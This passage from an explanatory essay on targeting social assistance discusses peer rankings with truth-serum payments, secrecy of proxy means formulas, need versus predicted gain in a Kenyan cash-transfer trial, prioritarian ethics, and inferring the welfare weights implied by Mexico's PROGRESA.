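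The researchers tested two remedies, again assigning them at random. In some groups, participants knew that the others would see their rankings. This made their rankings of others more accurate when nothing was at stake, but had no effect when grants were at stake. In other groups, the researchers paid participants for truthful answers. Since nobody can check every answer, they used a method called the Robust Bayesian Truth Serum. Each person gives a ranking and predicts how the others will rank, and her payment is calculated by comparing both with the others' answers. Because a person's honest opinion also affects what she expects others to think, she earns the most on average by telling the truth, under certain assumptions.

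These payments made people's rankings of others substantially more accurate and reduced favouritism towards relatives and friends. They did little to improve self-rankings, so a programme should probably ignore those. Masetto and Ubfal (2023), in *Targeting High Ability Entrepreneurs*, reproduced the study's main findings and found only a minor coding error.

The programme bears the financial cost. The researchers told participants that truthful answers would earn them an extra 100 rupees each on average, or about 8 dollars for a group of five, and each group shared one or two grants of 100 dollars. Neighbours bear a social burden, because they have to judge each other. Participants ranked behind privacy screens so that they couldn't coordinate their answers, but if a village repeated the exercise every year, friends could agree in advance to rank each other highly. Hussam and colleagues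 acknowledge that they don't know how people would behave once they had experienced the payments. Because the payment formula is complicated, they also didn't explain it to participants, who had to trust that honesty would earn them more, just as applicants to a proxy means test have to trust a formula they can't see.

### Secrecy and accountability

Governments publish the questions in their targeting surveys but almost always keep the weights secret. Colombia's experience is limited evidence for this secrecy, because the government gave the formula to officials who controlled the records and could gain votes by changing them. We therefore can't tell from it what happens when applicants learn the formula but cannot edit the records. A ministry can also fight this kind of fraud without secrecy, by taking data entry away from municipalities and regularly searching for identical answers, which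 would have exposed Colombia's 45,000 identical scores.

Secrecy also affects families unequally, because a mayor's cousin may learn which answers matter while a family without connections does not. In the example of the borrowed children, cheating distorted the list because some families could do it more easily than others. Publishing the formula could make the list fairer if those families' advantage comes from inside knowledge, but worse if it comes from technical skill or helpful relatives. Researchers could find out which is more common, but they would have to show a real formula to some applicants, who might pass it on.

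Secrecy also makes results harder to contest, as for the Jordanian family with the old car, and prevents outside researchers from checking whether the weights are out of date or unfair to a particular region. Suppose the Kenyan estimate is right and publishing the formula makes payments 8% less accurate. Someone who cares only about getting money to the poorest would keep the formula secret, while someone who thinks people are entitled to check decisions about their lives may accept that loss. Better measurements could change the percentage, but people would still have to judge how much accuracy this right is worth.

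Not all manipulation is clearly bad. If a sick widow hides a television she bought when she could still work, her score becomes more accurate, because the formula counts the television as a sign of prosperity. Camacho and Conover ask whether manipulation was harmful in Colombia, where officials lowered scores but did not raise them. The manipulation may have increased welfare if it helped people in need, but if people gained because of their political connections, it probably wasted money that poorer people needed. Björkegren and colleagues show in a simulation that manipulation can improve a formula's accuracy if the people a programme is meant to reach can manipulate it more easily than others can.

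A survey with no benefits at stake could help show whether the people who cheat are poorer than those who lose out. But even if they are poorer on average, their cheating harms honest people. When places are limited, a widow who admits to owning a television may lose her place to an equally sick widow who hid hers. An appeal would let both widows explain openly why the television is a misleading sign of how poor they are, but only if they knew that it had counted against them.

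## Should aid go to the poorest or to those who would gain most?

Even a perfectly accurate formula that nobody could game would only identify the poorest households. A ministry might also want to know which households the money would help most, and those could be different households.

A large grant can buy a cow, but a cow is of little use to someone who has no grazing land or is too ill to look after it. That lack of land or health may also be why the person is poor. A slightly better-off family with two working adults and a market stall may turn the same grant into a lasting income. The Malawian chiefs may have reasoned this way when they gave more subsidised fertiliser to farmers who expected larger gains from it. But the poorest sometimes gain most, as when a hungry family benefits more from an extra meal than a well-fed one would.

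### Weighing a small gain against a larger one

Suppose household A consumes 1 unit per person and would gain 0.1 from a transfer, while household B consumes 2 and would gain 0.3. A planner who cares more about gains to poorer people can multiply each gain by consumption to the power −ρ. A then comes first when

0.1 × 1^(−ρ) > 0.3 × 2^(−ρ), which means 2^ρ > 3, or ρ > log 3 / log 2 ≈ 1.58.

| ρ | Weight on B's gain (A's is 1) | A's weighted gain | B's weighted gain |
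|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.100 | 0.150 |
| 1.58 | 1/3 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.100 | 0.038 |

ρ measures how quickly a gain loses importance as the recipient gets richer. At ρ = 1.58, a gain counts three times as much for someone who consumes half as much, which exactly offsets B's larger gain.

Hanna and Olken's σ is the same quantity, and their value of 3 would put A far ahead. But they assumed that a transfer raises every recipient's consumption by the same amount, so they could not detect a conflict between need and gain.

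### Estimating what each household would gain

*Targeting Impact versus Deprivation* (Haushofer, Niehaus and colleagues, 2025) looked for this conflict in GiveDirectly's programme in Siaya, Kenya. Niehaus co-founded GiveDirectly. The trial covered 653 villages. In villages chosen at random, GiveDirectly paid every household with a thatched roof about 1,000 dollars over eight months, roughly three-quarters of a household's average yearly spending. Between 35% and 40% of households qualified.

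A household's treatment effect is the difference between how it fares with the money and how it would have fared without it. Nobody can observe both, but a randomised trial lets researchers compare similar households in villages that received money and villages that did not. If 20 recipient households, each with five members and some livestock, average $1,100 in consumption, and 20 similar households that received nothing average $800, the estimated gain for such a household is $300.

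The researchers used a machine-learning method called a causal forest to decide which households count as similar. It builds many decision trees, each of which divides households by traits recorded before the payments. The splits separate households with large gains from those with small ones, whereas an ordinary tree's splits would separate rich from poor. The method uses one part of the data to choose each tree's splits and another to estimate gains, which makes chance patterns less likely to appear as real differences.

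The forest used 16 traits of the kind found in proxy means tests, such as household size, livestock and whether the household head was widowed. The researchers predicted each household's gain, and its consumption per person without the transfer, using only data from other households. They averaged these predictions over 21 months and repeated the procedure 150 times with different splits of the data. *GE Effects of Cash Transfers* (Haushofer, Miguel and colleagues, 2017) set out the analysis in advance, but the researchers later chose the 16 traits by hand because the planned selection procedure was not well defined.

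### The poorest half and the half that gained most

The researchers then compared the half of the 4,749 eligible households predicted to be poorest with the half predicted to gain most. The next table gives the results from the December 2022 version of the paper by Haushofer and colleagues, in dollars adjusted for local prices. The levels and gains are measured outcomes, and the researchers used the forest's predictions only to sort households into groups.

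| | Consumption | Assets | Income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level per person without the transfer, poorest half | 503 | 53 | 170 |
| Level per person without the transfer, half predicted to gain most | 911 | 336 | 323 |
| Gain per household, poorest half | 247 | 154 | 79 |
| Gain per household, half predicted to gain most | 405 | 188 | 94 |
| Share of the poorest half also predicted to gain most | 26% | 26% | 45% |

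If poverty and gains were unrelated, about 50% of the poorest half would also be in the half predicted to gain most. The overlap was much smaller for consumption and assets. The households predicted to gain most in consumption gained 64% more than the poorest half, but they were already much better off.

The evidence that the transfer affected some people more than others is much stronger for consumption than for assets or income. A test clearly rejected equal effects for consumption, but not for assets (p = 0.53) or income (p = 0.38). Even for consumption, the researchers' preferred 95% interval for the difference between the two groups runs from 268 dollars in favour of the high-gain group to 31 dollars in favour of the poorest.

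Household size was the best predictor of both poverty and gains. Larger households were better off per person and gained more in total, perhaps because they could spare a member to start something new. Old people and widows were more likely to be poor. Households predicted to gain most were more likely to have recently received a loan or been refused one, which suggests they had plans and lacked the money for them.

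The food results depend on whether gains are counted per household or per person. The poorest gained as much as the high-gain group on an index of food security, based on questions such as how often people skipped meals, but the high-gain group gained about twice as much in total food consumption. Every household got the same sum, so a large family can gain more in total but less per person. For example, a gain of 400 dollars shared by eight people is 50 each, while a gain of 240 shared by three is 80 each.

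### How redistributive must a planner be?

In their 2022 abstract, Haushofer and colleagues called targeting on deprivation alone generally unattractive "even when the social planner's preferences are highly redistributive". In the published abstract, they call it unattractive in this setting "unless the planner's preferences are extremely redistributive". The newer wording is more careful because, as the 2022 results already showed, a planner who cares enough about the poorest would choose them.

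To find the point where the planner switches, the researchers used the function

*W*(*y*) = (1 − e^(−α*y*)) / α,

where *y* is consumption per person and a higher α means a stronger preference for helping the poor. A planner who had to choose one half or the other would prefer the poorest half once α exceeded about 0.012 for consumption and assets, or 0.010 for income. A person with an α of 0.012 would accept 36 dollars instead of a 50% chance of 100. In a laboratory in Nairobi, people had an average α of about 0.001, so they would have asked for 49.

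This switching point is probably not extreme. With the power weights from the example of households A and B and the consumption figures in the table, the poorest half comes first when (911/503)^ρ is greater than 405/247, which means when ρ is above about 0.83. That is a weaker preference for the poor than the logarithm implies (ρ = 1), and much weaker than Hanna and Olken's ρ = 3. This calculation is rough because it ignores differences within each half, and Haushofer and colleagues report that power weights gave results qualitatively similar to their own.

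The effect of a given α depends on whether consumption is measured by the year or by the month. With α = 0.012, a gain to someone who consumes 503 dollars a year counts about 130 times as much as the same gain to someone who consumes 911. If their consumption is measured by the month, as 42 and 76 dollars, it counts only 1.5 times as much. The gains in the table differ by a factor of 1.64, so the reported switching point makes more sense for monthly amounts. If the amounts are monthly, a moderately redistributive planner would already choose the poorest half.

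A planner can instead rank households by the welfare each payment would add, without choosing between the two halves. At α = 0.015, the strongest preference tested, 64% of the households selected this way were outside the poorest half when the outcome was consumption, compared with 49% for assets and 41% for income. This is better evidence against using deprivation alone than the choice between the two halves, because even a planner who prefers the poorest half to the high-gain half can do better with a mixture.

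### Can anyone predict who will gain?

Programmes have much less evidence about gains than about poverty. A household survey can measure poverty in the absence of aid, but estimating gains reliably usually takes a randomised trial. Such a trial sometimes has to deny help to people who seem to need it more than those who receive it, a dilemma that Wilder and Welle (2024) describe in *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need*.

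Even with a large trial, choosing the households with the largest predicted gains tends to select those whose gains the model has overestimated. With ordinary least squares, the households that Haushofer and colleagues' planner would choose had a predicted average gain of 816 dollars but an actual average gain of 354. The causal forest underestimated the gain, predicting 325 dollars for a group that gained 443.

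*Comparing Targeting Strategies for Maximizing Social Welfare with Limited Resources* (Sharma and Wilder, 2024) compares targeting by need with targeting by predicted gain in five randomised trials, including an Indian programme for the very poorest, a job training scheme and an experiment with smaller school classes. In most of the trials, people in greater need tended to gain more, though the estimates were imprecise. The school experiment was the only one in which targeting by predicted gain clearly did better. In the Indian programme, targeting by need did at least as well as targeting by predicted gain, even for a planner who gave no extra weight to the poor.

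Sharma and Wilder then simulated much better predictions by giving the model some information about each person's actual outcome. Targeting by gain now did better in all five trials. To prefer targeting by need, a planner would typically have had to value a gain to someone at the 75th percentile of need at least 4.5 times as much as the same gain to someone at the 25th. But people's actual outcomes were used both to rank them and to assess the ranking, so some of this advantage is probably luck miscounted as gains from aid.

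A ministry outside Kenya shouldn't assume that the Kenyan pattern applies there, although these results do not show that the pattern is wrong. In Niger, Premand and Schnitzer found no sign that choosing poorer households made the payments less effective. Where gains are hard to predict, targeting by need is a reasonable choice even for someone who only wants to maximise gains.

### Gains outside the survey period

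The Kenyan interviews took place between 9 and 31 months after payments began. Interviewers could miss food or medicine that a household bought soon after the first payment. They would also miss later benefits, such as the earnings of a child who stayed in school because of the grant. Households that spend the money immediately or save it for old age may therefore appear to gain little.

A longer study could change the ranking. Families that invested might move further ahead as their businesses grew, or their advantage might fade. Recipients in Siaya were still spending more than similar households up to seven years later, but that average does not show which recipients gained most.

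Haushofer and colleagues also warn that targeting by gains could deepen existing inequalities. Households headed by widows and those with few working-age adults gained less. If traders refuse to deal with a minority, its members will earn less from a grant, and so will receive fewer grants under a rule that favours large gains. The researchers suggest that such groups may need larger or longer support, or another kind of help, rather than exclusion. A government that runs several programmes could give business grants to people likely to use them well and regular payments to people who cannot work.

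### Priority to the worse off

Two beliefs could lead a planner to a ρ of 1.58. One is that money does less for people who already have more. If well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, this belief alone gives ρ = 1, and a utilitarian, who counts all gains in well-being equally, would pay household B. The other is the moral belief that a gain in well-being matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. In the simplest case the two effects add up, so the moral belief would have to contribute more than 0.58 to put household A first.

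Philosophers call this moral belief prioritarianism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025), a prioritarian applies a function that rises ever more slowly to each person's well-being, then adds up the results. The entry discusses an example from Thomas Nagel that Derek Parfit made famous. A parent with one sick child and one healthy child can move to the city, where the sick child can get treatment, or to a suburb that would be better for the healthy child. Parfit gives the healthy child a well-being of 20 in the city and 25 in the suburb, and the sick child 10 in the city and 9 in the suburb.

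A utilitarian chooses the suburb, because total welfare is 34 there and 30 in the city. A prioritarian may choose either, depending on the function used to value welfare. With a logarithm, the healthy child gains 0.22 from the suburb and the sick child gains 0.11 from the city, so the prioritarian chooses the suburb. With −1/*w*, which flattens out faster, the healthy child gains 0.010 and the sick child gains 0.011, so the prioritarian chooses the city. Prioritarianism therefore does not require aid to go to the poorest however much more others would gain from it.

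Other theories do give some people absolute priority. Under leximin, which compares outcomes by how the worst-off person fares, household A comes first no matter how much B would gain. Sufficientism gives absolute priority to people below a threshold. If the threshold is 1.5 units, A also comes first, but if it is 3, both households are below it and the size of their gains matters again.

All these theories are about how well people's whole lives go, whereas targeting studies measure how people fare over a few months or years. An old widow who is poor now may have had a comfortable life, and a young family that is doing slightly better may have been poor from the start. A prioritarian cannot tell from data on current consumption which of them is worse off over their whole lives.

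### Need as a claim in its own right

Someone may also think a hungry person is owed food whether or not it will ever help her earn more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes the dispute over such claims. Brian Barry argued that people always need things for some further purpose, so only the purpose matters. David Wiggins replied that some needs are different because they are for things a person must have to avoid harm. On Wiggins's view, a ministry need not show that feeding someone will make her productive.

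A claim based on need still depends on whether the aid would help. A cow would not help a bedridden widow, but food and medicine would, even if her income never rises. Much of the apparent conflict between need and gain disappears if a programme counts relief from hunger or pain as a gain. Some conflict remains because a better-off family might still benefit more, and people who believe that need gives people a claim to aid would say the widow still has one.

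Critics object that some needs could absorb any amount of aid. One person's medical treatment could use up a budget that would feed a village. In *Needs-Based Justice*, David Miller asks whether those in greatest need should always come first or whether everyone should get a share in proportion to their need. Proportional shares would prevent one person from taking everything, but they could leave the neediest with too little to survive.

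Another objection to distributing aid by need is that it is paternalistic, because officials decide what people need. Targeting by gain can be paternalistic too. If a ministry pays the families whose incomes would rise most, it favours people who use the money as the ministry would like. A widow who would rather spend the money on medicine than on a cow may miss out on aid, though cash programmes are supposed to let people choose for themselves. In practice, programmes often put need first. Liu, Ling and Lin (2026) find in *Who Is Prioritized?* that low income explains who receives China's minimum living allowance much better than predicted gains in food and education spending do.

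## What values does an existing rule already express?

Officials who direct a benefit to people with low incomes may care more about the poor, or they may expect the poor to gain more from the money. Either motive can produce the same list of recipients. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) developed a method for telling these motives apart. They start with a programme and look for the welfare function that would make its choices the right ones, whereas Hanna and Olken chose a welfare function and looked for the programme that did best by it.

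If the method finds that a rule gives more weight to one group's gains than to another's, this means that someone with those values, who knew what each household would gain, would have produced roughly the same ranking. It does not reveal what anyone was thinking.

### From a ranking to a set of weights

The researchers first estimate how much each household would gain from the programme, using a randomised trial, as in the Kenyan study of need and gain.

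They then write the value of paying household *i* as

Δ*S_i* = *w*(*x_i*) × (*b*₁ × Δ*v_i1* + *b*₂ × Δ*v_i2* + … + *a*).

Each Δ*v* is the household's gain in one outcome, such as consumption or child health, and each *b* is the value of one unit of that outcome. The base value *a* is what the payment is worth regardless of its effect on the measured outcomes. The welfare weight *w* depends on the household's characteristics *x_i*, such as income or ethnicity, and multiplies everything in the brackets to give the total, Δ*S_i*.

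Finally, a computer searches for the values of *w*, *b* and *a* that best explain the programme's ranking. The model treats the ranking as a series of picks, first from all the households, then from those that remain, and so on. The probability that household *i* is the next pick is

exp(Δ*S_i*) / Σ exp(Δ*S_k*), summed over all the households not yet ranked.

If only two households remain, with totals of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being picked next. The formula allows for unexpected picks because officials make mistakes and researchers measure gains imperfectly. The computer chooses the weights that make the actual sequence of picks most probable. A ranking has no natural unit of value, so the researchers set *a* to 1 and measure the value of each outcome against it.

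### One ranking, three explanations

Suppose a rule ranks every household in group A above every household in group B. Consumption is the only outcome, and the base value is zero. Each household in B has a weight of 1, and a payment raises its consumption by 100 pesos. A household in A comes first whenever its weight times its gain in pesos is more than 100.

| Gain to a household in A | A comes first if its weight is above | Possible explanation |
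|---|---|---|
| 100 pesos | 1 | The rule must favour A |
| 200 pesos | 0.5 | The rule may treat both groups equally |
| 400 pesos | 0.25 | The rule may even count A's gains at half of B's |

The ranking sets only a lower limit on A's weight, so the rule could still favour A in the last two cases. To find the weight itself, researchers need households in the same group that gain different amounts. Suppose a household in B gains 100 pesos, and the rule ranks households in A above it if they gain more than 300 pesos and below it if they gain less. A gain of 300 pesos in A then counts as much as 100 in B, so A's weight is one-third of B's.

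Comparing households within a group also shows how a rule weighs different outcomes. If two households have the same characteristics, but a payment would raise consumption in one and prevent illness in the other, the rule's ranking of them shows which gain it gives more weight.

### Mexico's PROGRESA

Björkegren and colleagues applied the method to PROGRESA, which Mexico launched in 1997. The program paid poor households an average of 197 pesos a month, about 20 dollars at the time, if they visited a doctor regularly or kept their children in school. About 99% of enrolled households met the conditions.

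Within poor villages, the programme ranked households by a poverty score. Officials used income per person to classify households as poor or not poor, then fitted a formula that approximated this classification from traits such as family structure, indigenous language, occupation and housing. Community meetings reviewed the resulting lists but made few changes to them.

The government also ran a randomised trial in 506 villages, of which 320 joined the programme in 1998 and 186 had to wait until 2000. The researchers studied 7,767 households that had at least one child aged five or under and another aged 6 to 16. By late 1999, the programme had raised consumption per person by about 16% among eligible households and reduced illness among young children by about a sixth of a day per child each month. It had almost no average effect on missed school days.

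The next table converts the researchers' estimates into multipliers. A weight of 1.10 means the rule gives 10% more weight to a household with the trait than to an otherwise similar household without it.

| Trait | Apparent weight if gains are ignored | Weight once gains are included |
|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household head | 1.83 | 0.84 |
| Twice the income | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| One more member | 1.12 | 1.11 |
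| Head ten years older | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Head with at least middle school | 0.37 | 0.48 |

PROGRESA's rule appears to have given indigenous households no extra weight, and perhaps slightly less than others. The 95% interval for their weight runs from 0.80 to 0.96. The ranking alone suggests that the programme strongly favoured these households, but it doesn't account for how much more consumption they gained from the payments.

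A household with a lower weight can still come first if a payment helps it more. The researchers estimated the value of log consumption, *b*, at 6.07. Suppose a payment raises log consumption by 0.09 in a non-indigenous household and by 0.23 in an indigenous one, and the households are otherwise alike. The non-indigenous household's total is 6.07 × 0.09 + 1, or 1.55. The indigenous household has a weight of 0.84, so its total is 0.84 × (6.07 × 0.23 + 1), or 2.01. It would come first with any weight above about 0.65.

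The other weights changed much less. PROGRESA still favoured poorer, larger and less educated households after the researchers accounted for gains. The logarithm already favours poorer people, and the weight for income adds to that preference.

These weights describe only families with children in poor villages. They do not show how the programme valued an old widow living alone, because the analysis left out households without children.

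### Valuing consumption differently from the household

A household decides how much of a payment to spend, save or share. If it has divided its money as well as it can by its own standards, one more peso is worth about the same to it in any use. A government that trusted the household's judgement would therefore value the payment for easing the household's budget and give no separate credit for what the household bought. In the formula, *a* would capture the easier budget, and *b* would be zero for every outcome the household chooses.

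The estimate for consumption is 6.07, with an interval of 4.04 to 7.19, which is far from zero. So PROGRESA's ranking favored households that would consume more of the payment. Economists call it paternalism when a policy values people's choices differently than the people themselves do. *The hidden values in government policy decisions* (VoxDev, 2026) suggests that the designers might have worried that parents were spending too little on their children.

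On average, about 55% of a payment's value came from the base value and 45% from higher consumption. Health and schooling together contributed less than 1%, although policy documents named both as goals. Their share could be this small even if officials cared about both, because the payments hardly changed school attendance on average and the estimated values of a school day and a sick day are imprecise.

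The conditions attached to PROGRESA's payments are more direct evidence of paternalism, because the government paid parents to make particular choices for their children. The analysis treats the payments as unconditional.

### What Mexican residents preferred

In 2023 the researchers surveyed 429 Mexican residents to see whether they shared the programme's values. They asked which household traits the government should consider and used lists of choices to measure how much each trait mattered. They also asked how parents would trade off their children's health or schooling against cash, and how much society should value those outcomes compared with how much parents do.

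*(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2022) includes a sample question from a 2021 round that shows how the lists work. Two four-person households each earn 4,000 pesos a month, but a man heads household A and a woman heads household B. On each line, the respondent chooses between 600 pesos per person for A and an amount for B, which rises from 75 to 2,700 pesos over the list. Someone who switches to B when the offer reaches 300 pesos values a peso for B twice as much as a peso for A.

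The next table compares the residents' median weights with those implied by the 1999 score and by a revised score from 2003, when the government expanded the programme.

| Trait | 1999 score | 2003 score | Residents in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indigenous household head | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| Twice the income | 0.88 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| One more member | 1.11 | 1.09 | 1.02 |
| Head ten years older | 0.85 | 0.99 | 1.04 |
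| Head with at least middle school | 0.48 | 0.66 | 0.94 |

Björkegren and colleagues describe the residents' weights as similar to those of the original programme. The residents' preferences on income, household size and education went in the same direction but were weaker. The 1999 score roughly halved the weight of a household whose head had finished middle school, while residents reduced it by only 6%. For income and household size, the survey can't rule out that residents had no preference. The 2003 score was closer to the residents' weights on every trait in the table.

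The clearest difference in direction concerns indigenous households, which residents favoured and the 1999 score did not. But the residents' preference was small, and the survey method may have produced some of it. In the 2021 list, offers to household B rose in steps of 75 pesos. A respondent who thinks both households equally deserving might switch to B when its offer reaches 600 pesos, the same amount as A's. If researchers place the switching point halfway between 525 and 600 pesos, they get a weight of 1.07 for B, which was the median for indigenous households in 2023. If the 2023 lists used the same steps, the median resident may have wanted equal treatment. The 2021 round, with 315 respondents from an online panel, had found no clear preference either way.

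Another known problem with lists of this kind is order effects. In *Multiple Price Lists for Willingness to Pay Elicitation*, Jack, McDermott and Sautmann report a South African experiment in which these effects would have distorted their conclusions if left uncorrected. The Mexican respondents were also judging hypothetical households, more than 20 years after officials designed the programme.

Residents supported some paternalism. They valued children's health more than they expected parents to, and their answers to separate questions about whether the government should trust parents were consistent with this. They also put more emphasis on children and less on consumption compared with the 1999 score. The extra value they placed on a day of school, relative to consumption, was about three times the programme's.

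### Rankings built from other values

The method also works in reverse, building a ranking from a set of values. Björkegren and colleagues simulated five alternatives to the 1999 score, each paying the same number of households. The last three use the weights estimated from the 1999 score, but each counts gains in only one outcome.

| Values behind the ranking | Priority for indigenous households | Priority for higher income | Consumption compared with the real programme | School days missed per 100 children | Sick days per 100 young children |
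|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1999 score | +0.61 | −0.24 | – | 16.9 | 64.5 |
| Residents' values | +2.29 | −0.34 | +1.4% | 16.2 | 63.4 |
| Equal weights for all households | +1.99 | −0.18 | +1.6% | 16.9 | 64.9 |
| Only consumption counts | +2.37 | −0.38 | +1.6% | 17.2 | 65.1 |
| Only schooling counts | −0.11 | +0.30 | −0.5% | 14.6 | 64.1 |
| Only child health counts | −0.02 | +0.18 | −0.9% | 17.2 | 60.0 |

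*Outcomes are monthly. A positive priority means that households with the trait rank higher.*

An official who cared only about schooling would put richer and smaller households first, because the payments reduced their children's absences most. That ranking would cut missed school days by about 14%, but consumption would be slightly lower. An official who gave every household equal weight would put indigenous households well ahead, since they gained most in consumption. The size of their priority is hard to compare with the real programme's, because only the simulated ranking follows its formula exactly.

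VoxDev describes the real programme as quite close to the one that residents' values would produce. The average outcomes are close, but averages can hide large differences in who gets the money. About 86% of the households in the sample were eligible for PROGRESA, so even a very different ranking could replace only a small share of the recipients, though each household that lost its place would lose the whole payment.

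### Separating values from gains

The method must assume that at least one trait affects how much a household gains but has no direct effect on its welfare weight. Economists call this an exclusion restriction. Without it, the researchers could set the value of every outcome to zero and explain the whole ranking with welfare weights alone, or choose a mixture of the two that fits equally well.

For PROGRESA, the excluded traits described family composition, such as the number of women aged 20 to 34 or men aged 55 and over. Björkegren and colleagues argue that the government was unlikely to value a child's welfare differently because of who else lived in the house.

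That is plausible as a statement about officials' principles, but family composition can also indicate need. A household with several old people may be poorer than its reported income suggests. If such households also consume more of each payment, a rule that simply favours needy households will appear to value gains in consumption. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge this problem in general. It is a particular concern with PROGRESA because officials used family structure, among other traits, to build a score that identified people with low incomes, not one that predicted gains. The high value on consumption may therefore partly reflect need that the other traits missed.

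Researchers who doubt the exclusion restriction can fix some of the values in advance and estimate the rest. When Björkegren and colleagues assumed that only one outcome mattered, and set its value well below their main estimate for consumption, indigenous households received a positive extra weight. In most of these versions, this weight was smaller than the ranking alone would suggest.

### The shape of the utility curve

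The result for indigenous households also depends on how the researchers measure consumption. Suppose a payment raises one household's consumption from 100 to 120 pesos per person and another's from 250 to 275. The second household gains more in pesos (25 against 20), but the first gains more in logarithms (0.18 against 0.10). If the rule ranks the first household higher, a researcher who uses pesos will conclude that the rule favours that household, while one who uses logarithms may conclude that it ranks higher only because it gains more.

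When Björkegren and colleagues measured consumption in pesos instead of taking its logarithm, the weight for indigenous households became positive, though it was still much smaller, relative to the other weights, than the ranking suggests. An early draft, *(Machine) Learning what Policymakers Value* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2021), also used pesos and found a higher weight for these households, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no preference. The draft also used a different sample and a different form for the weights, so the utility curve may not explain the whole change.

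The researchers prefer the logarithm because a study of self-reported well-being in Mexico found no evidence against it. That supports the factual claim that an extra peso does less for people who have more. But if the true curve is flatter or steeper than a logarithm, the method will wrongly count part of that difference as a preference between households.

The 2022 draft concluded that PROGRESA gave indigenous households a lower weight. The 2025 paper concludes, more cautiously, that it did not give them a higher one. Even that conclusion depends on the logarithm and on having the full ranking. When the researchers used only whether each household was eligible, the estimated weight was positive again, though its interval came close to including the value for no preference.

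### Noisy gains and mistaken beliefs

Every gain in the model is a prediction. If the predictions are noisy, they explain less of the ranking than the true gains would, and the model may attribute the rest to traits such as ethnicity or education.

The researchers checked in several ways whether noise in the estimated gains affected their results. They repeated the procedure many times with different random weights on the households, so that their intervals reflect uncertainty in the gains as well as in the values. They replaced ordinary least squares with a causal forest. They also used a correction that adds more noise to the predictions, measures how the results change, and extrapolates back to the case with no noise. The results remained similar, so noise is a less serious worry than the exclusion restriction or the utility curve.

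Even perfect estimates of households' gains would not reveal an official's intentions if the official was wrong about those gains. Suppose an official believes that a payment is worth 100 pesos to every household, and chooses to count indigenous households' gains one and a half times as much as others'. The official's ranking then values payments to indigenous households at 150. If those households actually gain 200 pesos each, and others gain 100 as expected, the inferred weight would be 150/200, or 0.75, which wrongly suggests that the official valued indigenous households' gains less than others'. PROGRESA's designers drew up the original score before the trial had measured anyone's gains, so they could easily have made this kind of mistake.

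Statistical shortcuts can look like values too. Education may have helped the formula predict poverty that a single report of income missed, so the low weight for educated household heads need not mean that officials thought they deserved less. Similarly, if a rule discriminates by race but the researchers leave race out of the model, the results may show a preference about income instead. Björkegren and colleagues therefore recommend including any trait that people suspect influences decisions, whether or not they think it should.

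### An implied value is not a justification

If a mayor puts political supporters at the top of a list, the ranking also implies values, and the method would show a high weight on supporting the mayor. Finding that weight would be a reason to change the list. A weight that matches a survey can also be wrong, since most residents could undervalue a minority.

Björkegren and colleagues propose that officials use the method to run a "value audit" on a planned rule before adopting it. VoxDev adds that civil society groups could do the same without a government's permission and present the results at a public hearing. The groups would still need good estimates of who gains, and the verdict could change depending on which traits they excluded and which utility curve they chose. If an audit reported only one version, officials or campaigners could pick the assumptions that suited them.

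If an audit finds that a rule gives indigenous households a weight of 0.84, a ministry that wants to count everyone's gains equally has a reason to move them up the list. A ministry that wants to rank people by need alone could reply that it never meant to consider gains, and that the low weight is a side effect. Better estimates could show whether the 0.84 is accurate, but either ministry would still have to defend its reason for ranking people that way.

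## Can an algorithm be fitted to the considered preferences of the people affected?

A value audit infers the values implied by a finished rule. A ministry could instead ask people what they value and build the rule from their answers. Ideally it would use their considered preferences, meaning what they want once they know the facts, have reflected and have heard other people's views. Researchers have mostly worked with answers that are easier to collect, such as a village's ranking of its households or quick choices in an online survey.

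### Three different questions

Officials can ask people who is poor, who should come first in a particular case, or what the programme should achieve. One person's answers can favour different households. A villager may believe a young family is poorer than a widow, want the widow to get the last available payment because she can't work, and still think the programme's main purpose is to lift children out of poverty.

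| Question | Example | How an answer can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Who is poor? | Is the widow worse off than the young family? | The respondent doesn't know how the two households live |
| Who should come first? | Should the last payment go to the widow or the family? | The respondent is wrong about the households, or can't see what the same choice would do across a whole programme |
| What should the programme achieve? | Is it better to reach more poor households or to give each one more? | The respondent misunderstands the options, or would answer differently after hearing from others |

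The facilitators in the Indonesian villages asked the first question, because they wanted to know which of two households was better off. The Mexican survey combined the second and third questions, since respondents were asked to choose between households and to value outcomes such as children's health.

### A points formula with the villagers' weights

Follett and Henderson (2022), in *A Hybrid Approach to Targeting Social Assistance*, propose a formula that looks like a proxy means test but takes its weights from community rankings. Residents in a sample of communities rank their neighbours, and statisticians find the weights that best reproduce those rankings. The programme then applies the formula everywhere, including in places that never held a meeting. The hybrid method in the Indonesian experiment was different, because officials there used a formula to shorten a village's list.

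The model assumes that each household has a hidden score of the form

*score = (weight 1 × trait 1) + (weight 2 × trait 2) + … + noise*

and that villagers rank households in the order of these scores, from poorest to richest. The noise follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. It covers everything the listed traits leave out, including villagers' mistakes. If one household's traits give it a full point more than another's, villagers will rank it as the richer of the two about 76% of the time.

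The method is Bayesian, so it starts with a rough belief about each weight and revises it using the data. The starting belief is a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 2.5, meaning that most traits probably matter little but a few may matter a lot. This keeps a small sample from moving the weights too far. The computer draws hidden scores that fit both the villagers' ranking and the current weights, then draws new weights that fit those scores. It repeats these two steps 4,000 times, discards the first half, and averages the weights from the second half.

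The ratio of two weights shows how villagers trade one trait against another when they rank households. If the weights are 0.5 for a motorbike, 0.25 for each cow and −0.5 for being headed by a widow, a motorbike counts as much as two cows. A widow-headed household with two cows ranks level with an otherwise similar household that has no cows and is not headed by a widow. In a proxy means test, the same ratio would mean that owning a motorbike is associated with as much extra consumption as owning two cows.

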